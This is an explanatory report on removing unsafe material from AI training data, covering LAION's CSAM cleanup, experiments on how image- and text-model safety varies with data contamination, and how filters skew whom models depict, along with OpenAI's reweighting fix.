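LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. In early 2023, it had computed exact hashes of its images to detect anyone swapping the picture behind a link (LAION, 2024). For the cleaned version, it compared those hashes with about 16 million from the Canadian centre and Britain's Internet Watch Foundation, and with a smaller list from Thiel. It removed 2,236 matching links without opening any of them.

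The number of matches depended heavily on the hash list. The Canadian centre's 14 million hashes matched 1,129 images, while the Internet Watch Foundation's 2.2 million matched 18. LAION describes 2,236 as a strict upper limit on links to material known to these organisations, because many of the links were probably dead. That limit holds only for exact copies, since a resized copy of a known image has a different MD5 hash and could have escaped the search.

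Publishing a corrected dataset also risked exposing the abuse images, because anyone could compare the old and new versions to find the 2,236 deleted links. LAION hid these deletions by removing tens of millions of other links at the same time. In one version, it removed links that had both a suspicious caption and an unsafe score above 0.95. In the "research-safe" version, it removed everything that scored above 0.45, which brought the total removed to 176 million links, about 3% of the original.

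The research-safe version is the vetted list that Aubin and colleagues used for MONET, so most of the vetting was another automatic score, with a threshold that LAION chose by looking at samples. Other developers use different thresholds. *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026), a study of fast image generators, kept only images that LAION's tool scored below 0.2, which preserved more than 90% of LAION-Pop, a smaller collection drawn from LAION-5B.

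### Why the law makes CSAM hard to filter

Almost every step of OpenAI's procedure requires someone to possess or look at unsafe images, which can be a crime when the images are CSAM. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers* (2026) explains that German law penalises possessing, distributing and generating such material. 404 Media reported that most American institutions are not allowed to view suspected CSAM even to verify it, which is why Thiel's team needed the Canadian centre. Canadian law has exceptions for research, and the Internet Watch Foundation works under an agreement with British prosecutors.

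An ordinary developer therefore cannot collect a few hundred examples, have labellers correct the classifier's mistakes or inspect the nearest neighbours of a confirmed image. Even Thorn, which specialises in this work, relies on partners authorised to hold the material. Mithani (2025) reports in *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that when one of Thorn's classifiers performs badly, its engineers must wait for those partners to report back. Testing is difficult for the same reason. Kale, Portnoff and colleagues note in *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* that there is no public benchmark for comparing detectors of CSAM prompts and outputs. They add that imperfect detection, the size of datasets and the harm that viewing the material does to moderators make complete removal hard to guarantee.

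Developers building a nudity filter can end up with child sexual abuse images in their training data. In October 2025, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported nearly 680 known or suspected abusive images of minors in NudeNet, a set of more than 700,000 pictures that researchers use to train nudity classifiers. The dataset had been available for download since 2019, and the centre found more than 250 academic works that cited it, used it or used a classifier trained on it. The review did not search for abuse material new to the centre, so the true number of abusive images could be higher.

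Developers can avoid this problem by removing a broader category that they can legally study, such as all explicit images or all images of children. Thiel came to favour such drastic changes over deleting individual links. However, Redmiles and Troncoso (2025), in *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, found that current detectors could not remove every image of a child from a dataset.

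The law can also discourage developers from searching for known child sexual abuse material (CSAM), because a company that scans its data may discover that it holds illegal images. A US bill introduced in July 2025, the PROACTIV AI Data Act, would have the government's standards institute write voluntary practices for screening training data. Companies that followed them would get limited protection from liability, according to Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025). The practices would cover only known CSAM, though the bill would also fund research into new ways of detecting CSAM.

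## Does removing unsafe training data make a model safer?

While preparing DALL·E 2, OpenAI tested its data filters on GLIDE, an earlier image generator. It trained two copies of GLIDE with the same settings, one on the full dataset and one on the filtered dataset. OpenAI found that the copy trained on filtered data generally produced less explicit or violent material when people asked for it, but did not say how much less.

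*No Safe Dose*, which appeared in May 2026, describes a far more detailed experiment. Felix Friedrich and colleagues trained the same image model many times on datasets with different shares of unsafe images, and measured how often each version produced unsafe images. Friedrich works at Black Forest Labs, which makes the FLUX image generators and supplied some of the computing power for the study. The company has a commercial interest in how people explain unsafe outputs. The team offers its models, images and labels to other researchers, who can use them to check the results.

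### One image model, seven datasets

The model has 1.2 billion weights. The main versions differed only in their training data, and each trained for 100,000 steps with 256 images per step, or about 25.6 million image views. The starting collection held 7.94 million captioned images, all made by other image generators, mainly FLUX and Midjourney. A guardrail model called LlavaGuard labelled 96,000 of them (1.2%) unsafe. LlavaGuard's nine categories include nudity, violence, weapons, self-harm and hate.

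The researchers made one dataset by deleting all 96,000 unsafe images. They made two others by repeating unsafe images until they made up 5% and 9.6% of the total, and drew three smaller datasets. Each trained model then generated images from the same 10,000 prompts, and the researchers used LlavaGuard to assess them.

| Training images | Contamination rate | Unsafe training images | Unsafe generation rate |
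|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 7.85 million | 0% | 0 | 16.6% |
| 7.94 million (original) | 1.2% | 96,000 | 20.6% |
| 8.24 million | 5% | 412,000, with repeats | 25.5% |
| 8.64 million | 9.6% | 829,000, with repeats | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26.2% |

More contamination led to more unsafe output, but the effect levelled off. The researchers summarised it with a curve, in which *p* is the contamination rate in per cent:

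unsafe generation rate = 16.6 + 10.6 × *p*^1.16 ÷ (1.2^1.16 + *p*^1.16)

The fraction is zero when there is no contamination, one half when *p* is 1.2, and close to one when *p* is large, so the predicted rate never rises above about 27%. The formula has four adjustable numbers and the team fitted it to only seven models, so it is best read as a description of these results.

A filter that misses half of the unsafe images may deliver less than half of the possible benefit. The team trained an extra model at 0.6% contamination and tested it on 4,000 of the prompts. Its unsafe generation rate was 18.4%, compared with 20.0% at 1.2% contamination and 15.6% at zero. Removing half of the unsafe images therefore lowered the rate by 1.6 percentage points, and removing the other half lowered it by another 2.7. Each rate has a sampling error of about 0.6 points, so the exact split is uncertain.

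Removing the unsafe images did not consistently lower picture quality on any of three standard automatic measures. These measures compare the outputs with real photographs, with the prompts and with learned human preferences.

### Does the share or the number of unsafe images matter?

A larger dataset with the same contamination rate contains more unsafe images. If the total number affected the model's safety, a company would have to filter more strictly as its dataset grew.

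The experiment suggests that removing unsafe training data does not necessarily make a model safer. When 1.2% of the training images were unsafe, the model trained on 96,000 unsafe images generated unsafe content at a rate of 20.6%, and the model trained on 12,100 did so at 21.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model trained on only 1,200 unsafe images had a higher rate than both. The researchers suspect that its training set of 100,000 images had too little variety to produce a good model.

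Two models learned from the same 96,000 unsafe images. The unsafe generation rate was 20.6% when those images were spread among 7.94 million and 26.2% when they were in a dataset of one million.

The higher rate with the concentrated dataset could come from training on unsafe images more times, instead of from their higher share of the data. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so models with smaller datasets trained on each image more often, about 26 times with a million images and about three times with 7.94 million. Training on the concentrated dataset therefore used unsafe images roughly 2.5 million times, compared with 310,000 for the original.

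To test whether the share of unsafe images matters or only how many times the model sees them, the team trained the 0.6% model for another 100,000 steps. This doubled the number of times it saw unsafe images, roughly matching the 1.2% model after normal training. Its unsafe generation rate rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%, still below the 1.2% model's 20.0%. This supports the idea that the share matters, though the remaining gap is only 1.2 points and the team did the extended run once.

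If a model's safety depends on the share of unsafe images in its training data, adding acceptable images should also help, but it is much less efficient than deleting unsafe ones. To halve a 1.2% contamination rate in a dataset of 7.94 million images, a company would have to add another 7.94 million acceptable images or delete 48,000 unsafe ones.

### Ordinary prompts and adversarial prompts

Of the 10,000 test prompts, 9,000 were adversarial, meaning they were designed to obtain forbidden content, with 1,000 for each category of harm. Many came from sites such as Civitai, where people share image models and prompts, so they resemble what some users really ask for. The other 1,000 prompts were harmless.

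On the harmless prompts, the unsafe generation rate was about 1% for every model, regardless of contamination. The researchers attribute this to classifier noise. On the adversarial prompts, the rate rose from 18.3% with no contamination to 22.8% at 1.2% contamination, 28.2% at 5% and 29.2% at 9.6%.

The overall rates therefore depend heavily on the mix of prompts. Suppose a platform generates a million images a day and 1% of its prompts are adversarial. At the experiment's adversarial rates, the model trained on the original data would produce 2,280 unsafe images a day from those prompts, and the model trained on the clean data would produce 1,830. Filtering would be worthwhile because it would prevent 450 unsafe images a day, but most of the unsafe images would still reach the next check.

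The paper's claim of a "17-fold amplification" makes filtering sound more powerful than the results show. The claim compares 1.2% unsafe training images with 20.6% unsafe outputs, but 16.6% of outputs were unsafe even when the training data contained no images labelled unsafe. The unsafe images therefore account for about four percentage points, or a fifth of the unsafe outputs. The ratio also depends on the prompts. When they were harmless, only 0.9% of the same model's outputs were unsafe, which is less than the 1.2% of unsafe images in its training data.

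The other claim is that filtering lowers the adversarial rate by about ten points, or 35%. That figure compares the clean dataset with the 5% dataset, which the researchers created by duplicating unsafe pictures. Filtering the original collection lowered the rate from 22.8% to 18.3%, a reduction of about 20%.

Filtering also helped far more with some kinds of content than others. Weapons and drugs made up 37.5% of the unsafe training images, but training on the original dataset instead of the clean one raised the output rate for that category by only 0.8 points. Nudity made up 27.9% of the unsafe images, and its output rate rose by 1.8 points. Across the seven models, output rates for sexual content and nudity followed the contamination rate most closely, while those for hate and self-harm showed no clear relationship with it. A model needs examples to learn what a naked body looks like,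 but a humiliating scene may contain only ordinary people and objects. A company that can filter strictly for only a few categories should therefore start with nudity, sexual content and violence, even if another category is more common in its data.

Public image models show a similar pattern. The team ran its prompts through 17 models released between October 2022 and early 2026, and found that the unsafe generation rate rose by about six percentage points a year. The rate for nudity stayed flat, while the rate for self-harm rose steeply. Developers may be filtering nudity but not the other categories. However, newer models also follow prompts better and produce more realistic images, which by itself makes a judge more likely to flag them.

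### Why a clean dataset still leads to unsafe images

The 16.6% that remains without contamination is the most surprising result of the experiment, and the researchers tested several explanations for it.

LlavaGuard might have missed many unsafe training images. To test this, the team added three more classifiers and kept only the images that all four classified as safe. This removed another 14.7% of the clean dataset, but the unsafe generation rate only fell to 13.6%. Only 1% of the images that LlavaGuard had classified as safe were flagged by at least two of the three new classifiers. Missed images probably explain a few percentage points of the remaining rate, and the rest must have another cause.

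The researchers also tested whether the problem came from training on artificial pictures. They took 1.5 million real photographs from MONET, removed those that LlavaGuard flagged, and trained a new model on the rest. Its unsafe generation rate was higher, at 23.1%, so artificial training images cannot be the only cause. The experiment shows less about how well filtering works on photographs, because the researchers did not train a matching model on unfiltered ones. This is a significant gap for user-content platforms, since photographs are much of what their users post.

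The text encoder was a third possible cause. It had been trained earlier on other data, and the researchers left it unchanged, so it could represent the meaning of a violent prompt even if the image model had never been trained on a violent picture. They also tried CLIP, a widely used encoder, and SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP that other researchers had retrained to suppress unsafe meanings.

| Text encoder | Filtered data | Original data |
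|---|---:|---:|
| T5-Gemma (default) | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| CLIP | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| SafeCLIP | 9.6% | 13.0% |

The safety-trained encoder, SafeCLIP, reduced unsafe generations more than filtering the data did. With SafeCLIP and unfiltered data, the unsafe generation rate was 13.0%, lower than the default encoder's rate with filtered data. Filtering the data as well lowered the rate by about another 3.4 points. The fairest measure of the safety training is the comparison with ordinary CLIP, and on filtered data the rate was about five points lower with SafeCLIP. A company has to choose the encoder early, because the image model is trained to use that encoder's output and cannot easily switch to another.

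However, the encoder is not the whole explanation either. The researchers calculated the average difference between the default encoder's outputs for 400 unsafe prompts and for 400 safe ones, then subtracted this "unsafe direction" during image generation. The unsafe generation rate was 16.8% with the subtraction and 15.6% without it, so the subtraction did not help.

The team's remaining explanation, after ruling out others, is that the model builds unsafe pictures from safe parts. An image generator learns objects, poses, materials and settings from many different captions, and learns to combine them in new ways, such as a giraffe in a spacesuit. In the same way, it can draw a man lying on a pavement in a pool of red liquid by combining the pose from a picture of someone sunbathing with the liquid from a picture of spilt paint. Both of those pictures are harmless, so a filter should leave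 them in the training data. The evidence for this explanation is indirect, but it fits the finding that filtering barely affected categories such as hate, where the harm lies in the scene as a whole.

The same problem affects attempts to prevent models from generating CSAM. *Position* (2026) warns that a model can combine harmless depictions of children with adult content, even if its training data contains no abuse images. It is not yet known whether partly cleaning the data prevents such combinations. A developer could instead remove one of the two kinds of content completely. Redmiles and Troncoso discuss a model trained on data without people. Its developers could not get it to draw a person of any kind. This approach prevents direct misuse, but such a model is far less general than any existing commercial or open model.

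Less drastic filtering also discards things a company may want. *Pristine Models* (2026) points out that a picture containing a forbidden concept usually contains other useful visual information, as when a photograph of a celebrity also shows a market. It proposes aiming for a model that is as safe as one trained only on safe images but draws as well as one trained on everything. The concepts it aims to suppress include celebrities and copyrighted characters. Removing pictures should work better for these than for violent scenes, because a model can't easily assemble a particular person's face from pictures of other people.

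Whether a clean model produces a safe image also depends partly on chance. Friedrich's team took 256 of the test prompts and generated 16 images from each. For 57% of the prompts, all 16 images were safe, and for 2% all were unsafe. For the other 40% or so, the results were mixed. A user who gets a safe image from a bad prompt can therefore often get an unsafe one by trying again, and a platform that tests each prompt only once will underestimate this risk.

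### Fine-tuning on safe pictures makes the model less safe

Companies usually fine-tune an image model before releasing it, as Pinterest does for each of Canvas's editing tools. To copy this stage, the researchers fine-tuned every model in the same way on Alchemist, a set of about 3,000 attractive pictures, all of which the four classifiers labelled safe. They then repeated the test.

| Contamination rate in main training | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
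|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 16.6% | 25.3% |
| 1.2% | 20.6% | 26.6% |
| 5% | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| 9.6% | 26.4% | 32.2% |

The cleanest of these models worsened the most, with a rise of 8.7 points. The order of the models stayed the same, but the advantage of filtering the original dataset shrank from 4 points to 1.3. The remaining advantage is small, and chance could account for much of it.

A later test with only 1,000 steps produced the same rise of 8.7 points. This matters because 20,000 steps could be considered excessive for so few pictures, since the model sees each of them more than 1,600 times. The rate for the model with SafeCLIP rose by a similar amount, from 9.2% to 18.6%, so it remained safer than the default.

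The likely reason is that fine-tuning on attractive pictures made the models better at drawing everything, including the content the adversarial prompts were meant to produce. A blurred wound may pass a classifier that would flag a realistic one. If so, the models seemed safer before fine-tuning partly because they drew badly. A company should therefore test the model it plans to release, because a test before fine-tuning can make it look much safer than it will be for users.

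### Do the judges and the repeated runs agree?

LlavaGuard both chose the training images and judged the outputs, so a blind spot in it could affect both sides of the experiment. The researchers had the three other classifiers judge the same outputs:

| Judge | Clean data | Original data |
|---|---:|---:|
| LlavaGuard | 16.6% | 20.6% |
| ShieldGemma 2 | 19.3% | 22.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 9.2% | 11.0% |
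| Stable Diffusion's safety checker | 9.2% | 12.0% |

The rates at which the four classifiers flagged outputs differ by about a factor of two, because their policies and thresholds differ. But all four rated the clean model safest, the original one next and the 5% model worse than both. The direction of the effect is therefore much more certain than its size, although all four may share some mistakes. The figure of 16.6% means little without the name of the classifier that produced it. Which classifier is stricter also depends on the images being judged. Llama Guard flagged about 13% of the original training images, ten times as many as LlavaGuard, but only about half as many outputs.

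Random variation in training was larger than the main results suggest. The team trained five models on the clean data and five on the original data, changing only the random numbers used in training, and generated five sets of images with each model. The clean models averaged 17.7% and the original-data models 21.8%. Individual results for the clean models ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%, all below the lowest result for the original data, 20.6%.

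In the published results of this check, the first row of the grid contains the same five numbers as the first column for both datasets, which looks like a copying error. But the team also retrained the models on different hardware. Two runs on clean data both gave 15.6%, and two on the original data gave 20.0% and 19.7%, again a gap of about four points. A model three times larger showed a similar difference, 16.3% against 19.7%.

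### Should a language model learn from harmful text?

Platforms also train language models to power chatbots and write replies, and users' comments contain plenty of abuse. Developers commonly filter the text and then train the model to behave safely. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how developers removed sexual and other harmful material and personal data, trained a separate safety model from the same starting point, and combined what that model had learned with the abilities of another model.

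Researchers disagree about whether removing harmful text from the training data makes a model safer. Some have found that it gives lasting protection, while others have found that a model that has never seen such text is harder to make safe.

The best evidence for deletion concerns technical knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens, with and without documents on biology that might help someone make a weapon. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of about 6,200. The strictest version deleted all of these, more than 8% of the data. A milder version sent some of them to a classifier and restored those classified as harmless. Even the version that used the most computation added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

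The researchers then tested the models with questions on related but less dangerous biology. Each question had four possible answers, so random guessing would score 25%. When the prompt listed all four answers, the unfiltered model scored 43.0% and the two filtered ones scored 35.4% and 34.0%. In a second format, the prompt left out the choices, and the researchers checked which of the four answers the model rated most probable. The unfiltered model scored 36.3%, and the filtered ones scored 24.4% and 26.8%, about the same as guessing. The second format is probably the better test, because models can often pick out a correct answer from its form, such as its length. Always choosing the longest answer would have scored 46% on the original set of questions.

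Filtering hardly changed average scores on general tests, which were 56.1% for the unfiltered model, 55.5% with the strict filter and 57.9% with the milder one. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been filtered out, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge at all, but it quickly undid a rival safeguard added after training. With the image models, by contrast, fine-tuning on harmless data wiped out much of the benefit.

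When O'Brien and colleagues put a passage containing the answer into the prompt, the filtered models could still use it. A chatbot that searches the web or reads users' documents could therefore supply knowledge that its developers had removed from the training data.

### The case for keeping toxic text

In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied rude and hateful language instead of technical knowledge. They trained models with about a billion weights on a fixed amount of clean web text and added posts from 4chan, a lightly moderated forum known for offensive posts. The share of 4chan text ranged from zero to 25%, and they trained two models at each level.

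They reasoned that a model can avoid toxicity more precisely if it has a clear internal idea of it. Inside a model, a concept corresponds roughly to a direction in a space of numbers. There are more concepts than dimensions, so the directions overlap. The researchers measured how far a concept *i* overlaps with its closest neighbour:

entanglement of *i* = the largest value of |**v**ᵢ · **v**ⱼ| over all other concepts *j*

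Here **v**ᵢ and **v**ⱼ are the concepts' directions, each of length one. A value of zero means the model can change concept *i* without affecting any other, and a value near one means it barely separates concept *i* from another. In a tiny artificial model, concepts that were rare in the training data had high entanglement, which fell as the researchers added examples of them. They also found that, of the larger models, the one trained with 4chan posts represented toxicity more distinctly.

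They then tried several ways of making the finished models less toxic. One was steering, which shifts the model's internal numbers away from the toxic direction while it writes. An automatic scorer rated the models' replies to a set of prompts, many of them about minorities, from 0 to 100 for toxicity:

| Treatment after the main training | Clean text only | With 10% 4chan text |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
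| An instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Fine-tuning on good replies | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred replies | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 |

Before any treatment to reduce toxicity, the model trained on 4chan data was more toxic than the model trained without it, but after every treatment it was the less toxic of the two. Weak steering provides the most convincing evidence because it barely affected how well the model predicted ordinary text. Strong steering produced a very low toxicity score but made the model's language noticeably worse, almost doubling the number of words it was in effect choosing between. The best share of 4chan text in the training data was about 10%, and Li and colleagues advise developers to find their own figure by experiment.

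The researchers also attacked the models with 200 automatically generated adversarial prompts. With strong steering, 38.5% of the attacks succeeded against the 4chan model and 46% against the clean one. With only 200 prompts, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. The 4chan models also trained on more text, because the researchers added the posts to the clean data without removing anything. A loss of clean text therefore can't explain the results, but the experiment did not directly test what happens when a platform deletes toxic posts from its own data.

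### Rewriting instead of deleting

A third approach is to keep the subject and change the way the text treats it. *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) scored web pages from 0 (harmless) to 5 (most harmful). A language model then rewrote pages with some risk so that they explained the harm. For example, it turned a page showing a postcard of a 1920 lynching in Minnesota into a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The researchers used the worst pages to make dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request and explains why, and then articles that teach the same lessons.

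They trained models with 1.7 billion weights on different combinations of this material. All of the models then received ordinary safety training, after which they looked similarly safe. The differences appeared when the researchers fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems, which had nothing to do with safety, and measured how often they complied with harmful requests:

| Training text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
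|---|---:|
| Unfiltered web pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Pages scoring 0, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The above, plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The above, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

Deleting unsafe data alone made the model slightly worse, and each kind of rewritten text improved it. Adding a warning marker to harmful passages during training brought the rate down to about 8%, compared with about 30% when the marker was introduced only during fine-tuning. As the model writes, a program can check how likely each possible continuation is to lead to the marker and drop the riskier half.

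Maini and colleagues take this as evidence that safety "is not about censorship". They argue that a model never trained on harmful material doesn't learn how to respond to it. But they are inconsistent about whether their method makes the model refuse more acceptable requests. In one place they mention a modest increase, and in another, after a test with 300 harmless prompts, they say there seems to be none. Average scores on general tests stayed between 42.7% and 43.5% for all the combinations they tested, so deletion did not noticeably harm general ability here either.

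A follow-up, *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026), compared introducing safety material at the start of a 600-billion-token training run with introducing it later, after the model had learned from ordinary safe text for a while. Starting earlier did no obvious harm to the model's abilities and may have improved them.

### How far do the text results conflict?

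The three main text experiments seem to give opposite advice, but they measured different harms at different points in a model's life.

| | Harm | When the researchers measured it | Effect of leaving the text out |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Specialised biological knowledge | After the main training and after further fine-tuning | Less knowledge, which was hard to restore |
| Li and colleagues | Toxic language | Before and after treatment to reduce toxicity | Less toxic at first, more toxic after treatment |
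| Maini and colleagues | Complying with harmful requests | After safety training and then mathematics training | Slightly more compliance |

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because specialised facts appear in a small number of documents, and a model that wasn't trained on those documents can't infer the facts. Being rude or agreeing to a bad request requires no particular facts, and a model can pick up these tendencies from all sorts of text. Deleting documents should therefore keep a model from learning specialised facts but have little effect on these tendencies.

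They tested this on two of the models Maini's team had released, one trained on filtered text and one on unfiltered text. The filtered model resisted harmful fine-tuning only slightly better, and it was considerably easier to mislead with prompts that included examples of bad behaviour. This supports their explanation, though the models were small. The original experiments also differed in model size, filtering and tests, any of which might have contributed to the disagreement. A cleaner test would remove each kind of text separately from the same dataset and measure the same model before and after the same later training.

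The image results partly fit this explanation. Filtering worked best for nudity, which requires specific visual knowledge, and worst for hate, which a model can assemble from familiar parts. But fine-tuning on harmless data made even the cleanest image model generate unsafe images more often, whereas it did not restore the missing biological knowledge. Producing most unsafe images probably takes much less specialised knowledge than answering an expert question about a virus.

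A platform's choice also depends on who will control the model. If the company runs a chatbot on its own servers, it can apply steering to every reply, and some toxic text in the training data may make that steering work better. If it publishes the weights, anyone can leave the steering out and get the more toxic model, which had a toxicity score of 49.5 instead of 41.4 in Li's experiment. Deleting specialised dangerous knowledge makes sense in both cases, since a user who downloads the model can't recover it by turning off a safeguard.

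## How does filtering change whom a model depicts, and how can bias be reduced?

OpenAI's 2022 comparison of its two GLIDE models also showed that filtering had made the model more biased. For the prompt "a ceo", the model trained on the full dataset produced more images of men than women, while the one trained without the sexual and violent images produced images of almost only men.

OpenAI measured how far the filter had shifted the data by counting words in the captions, which was a useful check because the filter used only the images. The word "woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. If the two words had been equally common beforehand, "woman" would have fallen from 50% to about 48% of their combined uses.

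That shift looks too small to explain why nearly every woman disappeared from a set of images of chief executives. Losses may have been much heavier than average among some kinds of picture. Guidance, the standard way of amplifying a prompt's effect, can also turn a moderate majority in the training data into a near-total one in the output. OpenAI did not test either explanation.

It did suggest two reasons why the filter removed more pictures of women. The web may show women in sexual contexts more often than men, in which case even a perfect classifier would remove more pictures of women. The classifier may also have flagged pictures of women more readily than pictures of men, either because of a flaw in its training or because of how the policy defined sexual content.

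A filter can remove a larger share of the pictures of women than of men because more of them are sexual, or because the classifier wrongly flags more of the acceptable ones. In an invented example, a dataset has 10,000 pictures of women, 8% of them sexual, and 10,000 of men, 3% of them sexual. A perfect filter removes 800 pictures of women and 300 of men. If the classifier also wrongly flags 5% of the acceptable pictures of women and 2% of those of men, it removes another 460 and 194, for a total loss of 12.6% of the pictures of women and 4.9% of those of men. Better labels could prevent the wrongful removals, but the policy requires the others.

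The three quality scores in *No Safe Dose* would not reveal a change in whom a model depicts, because none of them measures who appears in the images. The paper also cites a finding that models can seem to exaggerate the bias in their data merely because people word prompts differently from training captions. OpenAI's comparison avoids this problem because both models received the same prompt.

### Reweighting the pictures that remain

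OpenAI corrected the imbalance by making some of the remaining pictures count more. In its example, a filter removes 75% of the dogs and 50% of the cats from a dataset with equal numbers of each. If there were 100 of each, 25 dogs and 50 cats remain, and a model trained on them will draw too many cats. Multiplying the model's training error for every dog by 2 restores the balance, because it has about the same effect as including each dog twice.

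Real datasets have no tidy list of the categories that a filter has thinned out, so OpenAI needed a way to calculate the correction for any picture. Let *u*(*x*) be how common pictures like *x* are in the unfiltered data, and *f*(*x*) how common they are in the filtered data. The right weight is the one that turns the second into the first:

weight(*x*) × *f*(*x*) = *u*(*x*), so weight(*x*) = *u*(*x*) ÷ *f*(*x*)

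Nobody can measure *u* and *f* directly for photographs, but a classifier can estimate their ratio. The engineers drew equal numbers of pictures from the two datasets and trained a classifier to guess which dataset each had come from. For a well-calibrated classifier,

P(unfiltered | *x*) = *u*(*x*) ÷ (*u*(*x*) + *f*(*x*))

and P(filtered | *x*) is the same with *f*(*x*) on top. Dividing one by the other cancels the bottom line and leaves the weight:

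weight(*x*) = P(unfiltered | *x*) ÷ P(filtered | *x*)

If the classifier gives a picture a 0.8 probability of coming from the unfiltered data, its weight is 0.8 ÷ 0.2, or 4. The formula also gives the right answer for the pets. Dogs make up half of the unfiltered data and a third of the filtered data, so their weight is 1.5, while cats get 0.75. Each dog therefore counts twice as much as each cat.

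The classifier must not predict the filter's decisions too accurately. Every picture that survived the filter is in both datasets, so a classifier that reproduced the filter's exact rule would give all the survivors the same probability, and the resulting equal weights would leave the bias uncorrected. OpenAI wanted a classifier that could recognize broad categories, such as dogs, but couldn't tell whether the filter would remove a particular picture of a dog. It therefore used a very simple classifier on top of a small version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text.

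After OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered model with these weights, its output was much closer to the unfiltered model's on the prompts where bias had appeared. The engineers also repeated the word count, this time weighting each caption by its image's weight. The frequencies of "man" and "woman" now each differed by 1% from the unfiltered data, one lower and the other higher. Reweighting reduced the shift for most, but not all, of the words they checked.

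Reweighting has a cost in variety, which statisticians express as an effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights)

If half of 1,000 pictures have a weight of 1 and half have a weight of 4, the weights add up to 2,500 and their squares to 8,500, so the dataset is worth about 735 equally weighted pictures. Heavier weights would lower that number further. They may also encourage memorisation, since a weight of 4 resembles four copies of the same picture, and copies led OpenAI's earlier model to reproduce its training data.

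Reweighting also cannot restore subjects that the filter removed entirely. If a nudity filter removes every picture of a woman breastfeeding, there are none left to weight, and if it leaves a handful, the model learns the subject from only those few. The heaviest weights go to the remaining pictures that most resemble the removed ones, and these may include unsafe pictures that the filter missed. OpenAI reported no test of whether the reweighted model was still as safe as the one trained on filtered data without reweighting, so anyone who uses the method should test this.

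Reweighting's biggest limitation is that it aims to match the unfiltered data, which can be biased too. OpenAI's unfiltered model drew more men than women as chief executives. OpenAI called bias in the original dataset a difficult problem and did not try to fix it in this work. Web data can be a poor standard. In *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps*, Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues (2023) compared LAION's collection of 400 million image-text pairs with its later English collection of two billion, and found that the rate of hateful captions was almost 12% higher in the larger one. They also had models trained on each collection match portraits to labels. With the larger collection, the tendency to match Black women's faces with the label "criminal" doubled, and for Black men's faces it rose fivefold.

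### Word lists and quality filters

Text filters can have an even stronger effect on who remains in a dataset. The best-known example is C4, a collection of web pages that Google researchers used to train the language model T5. They discarded every page that contained any word from a list of "bad" words originally compiled to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt the collection with and without this step. The list removed about 30 million of 395 million documents (8%) but 21% of the tokens, presumably because a long document is more likely to contain a listed word. When the researchers sorted a sample of 100,000 removed documents by topic, only 31% fell into largely sexual groups. Other groups covered medicine, science, law and politics.

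They also estimated each document's dialect, using a model that other researchers had built from tweets and US census data. The list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. Among the identity terms they checked, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to appear in removed documents, some of which discussed the law on same-sex marriage.

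However, the list was not the main reason C4 contains so little African American English. Such documents make up 0.07% of the finished collection, and would have made up only about 0.11% without the list, based on the removal rates. The dialect model may have missed many of them, since it learned from tweets and most web pages are not written like tweets. A word list could remove far more on a user-content platform, where posts read like tweets.

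Later research shows that the effect depends on the type of filter. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) sampled web pages, identified the people named in them, and applied seven filters that language model developers have used. "Post-colonial" covers people from formerly colonised countries and some minorities in Western ones.

| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
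|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| List of slurs | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Profanity classifier | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Toxicity classifier (fastText) | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Toxicity classifier (Perspective) | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia and the like | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages shared on Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

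Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filtering affects women most, which is true of most of the filters against harmful text. C4's list, for example, removes mentions of Western women almost twice as often as mentions of Western men. The quality filters in the last two rows, however, remove far more text and remove mentions of men more often. A developer who uses both kinds needs to measure the combined result, because the shifts may partly cancel out. Perspective treated the four groups almost equally, so a toxicity filter does not have to affect some groups much more than others.

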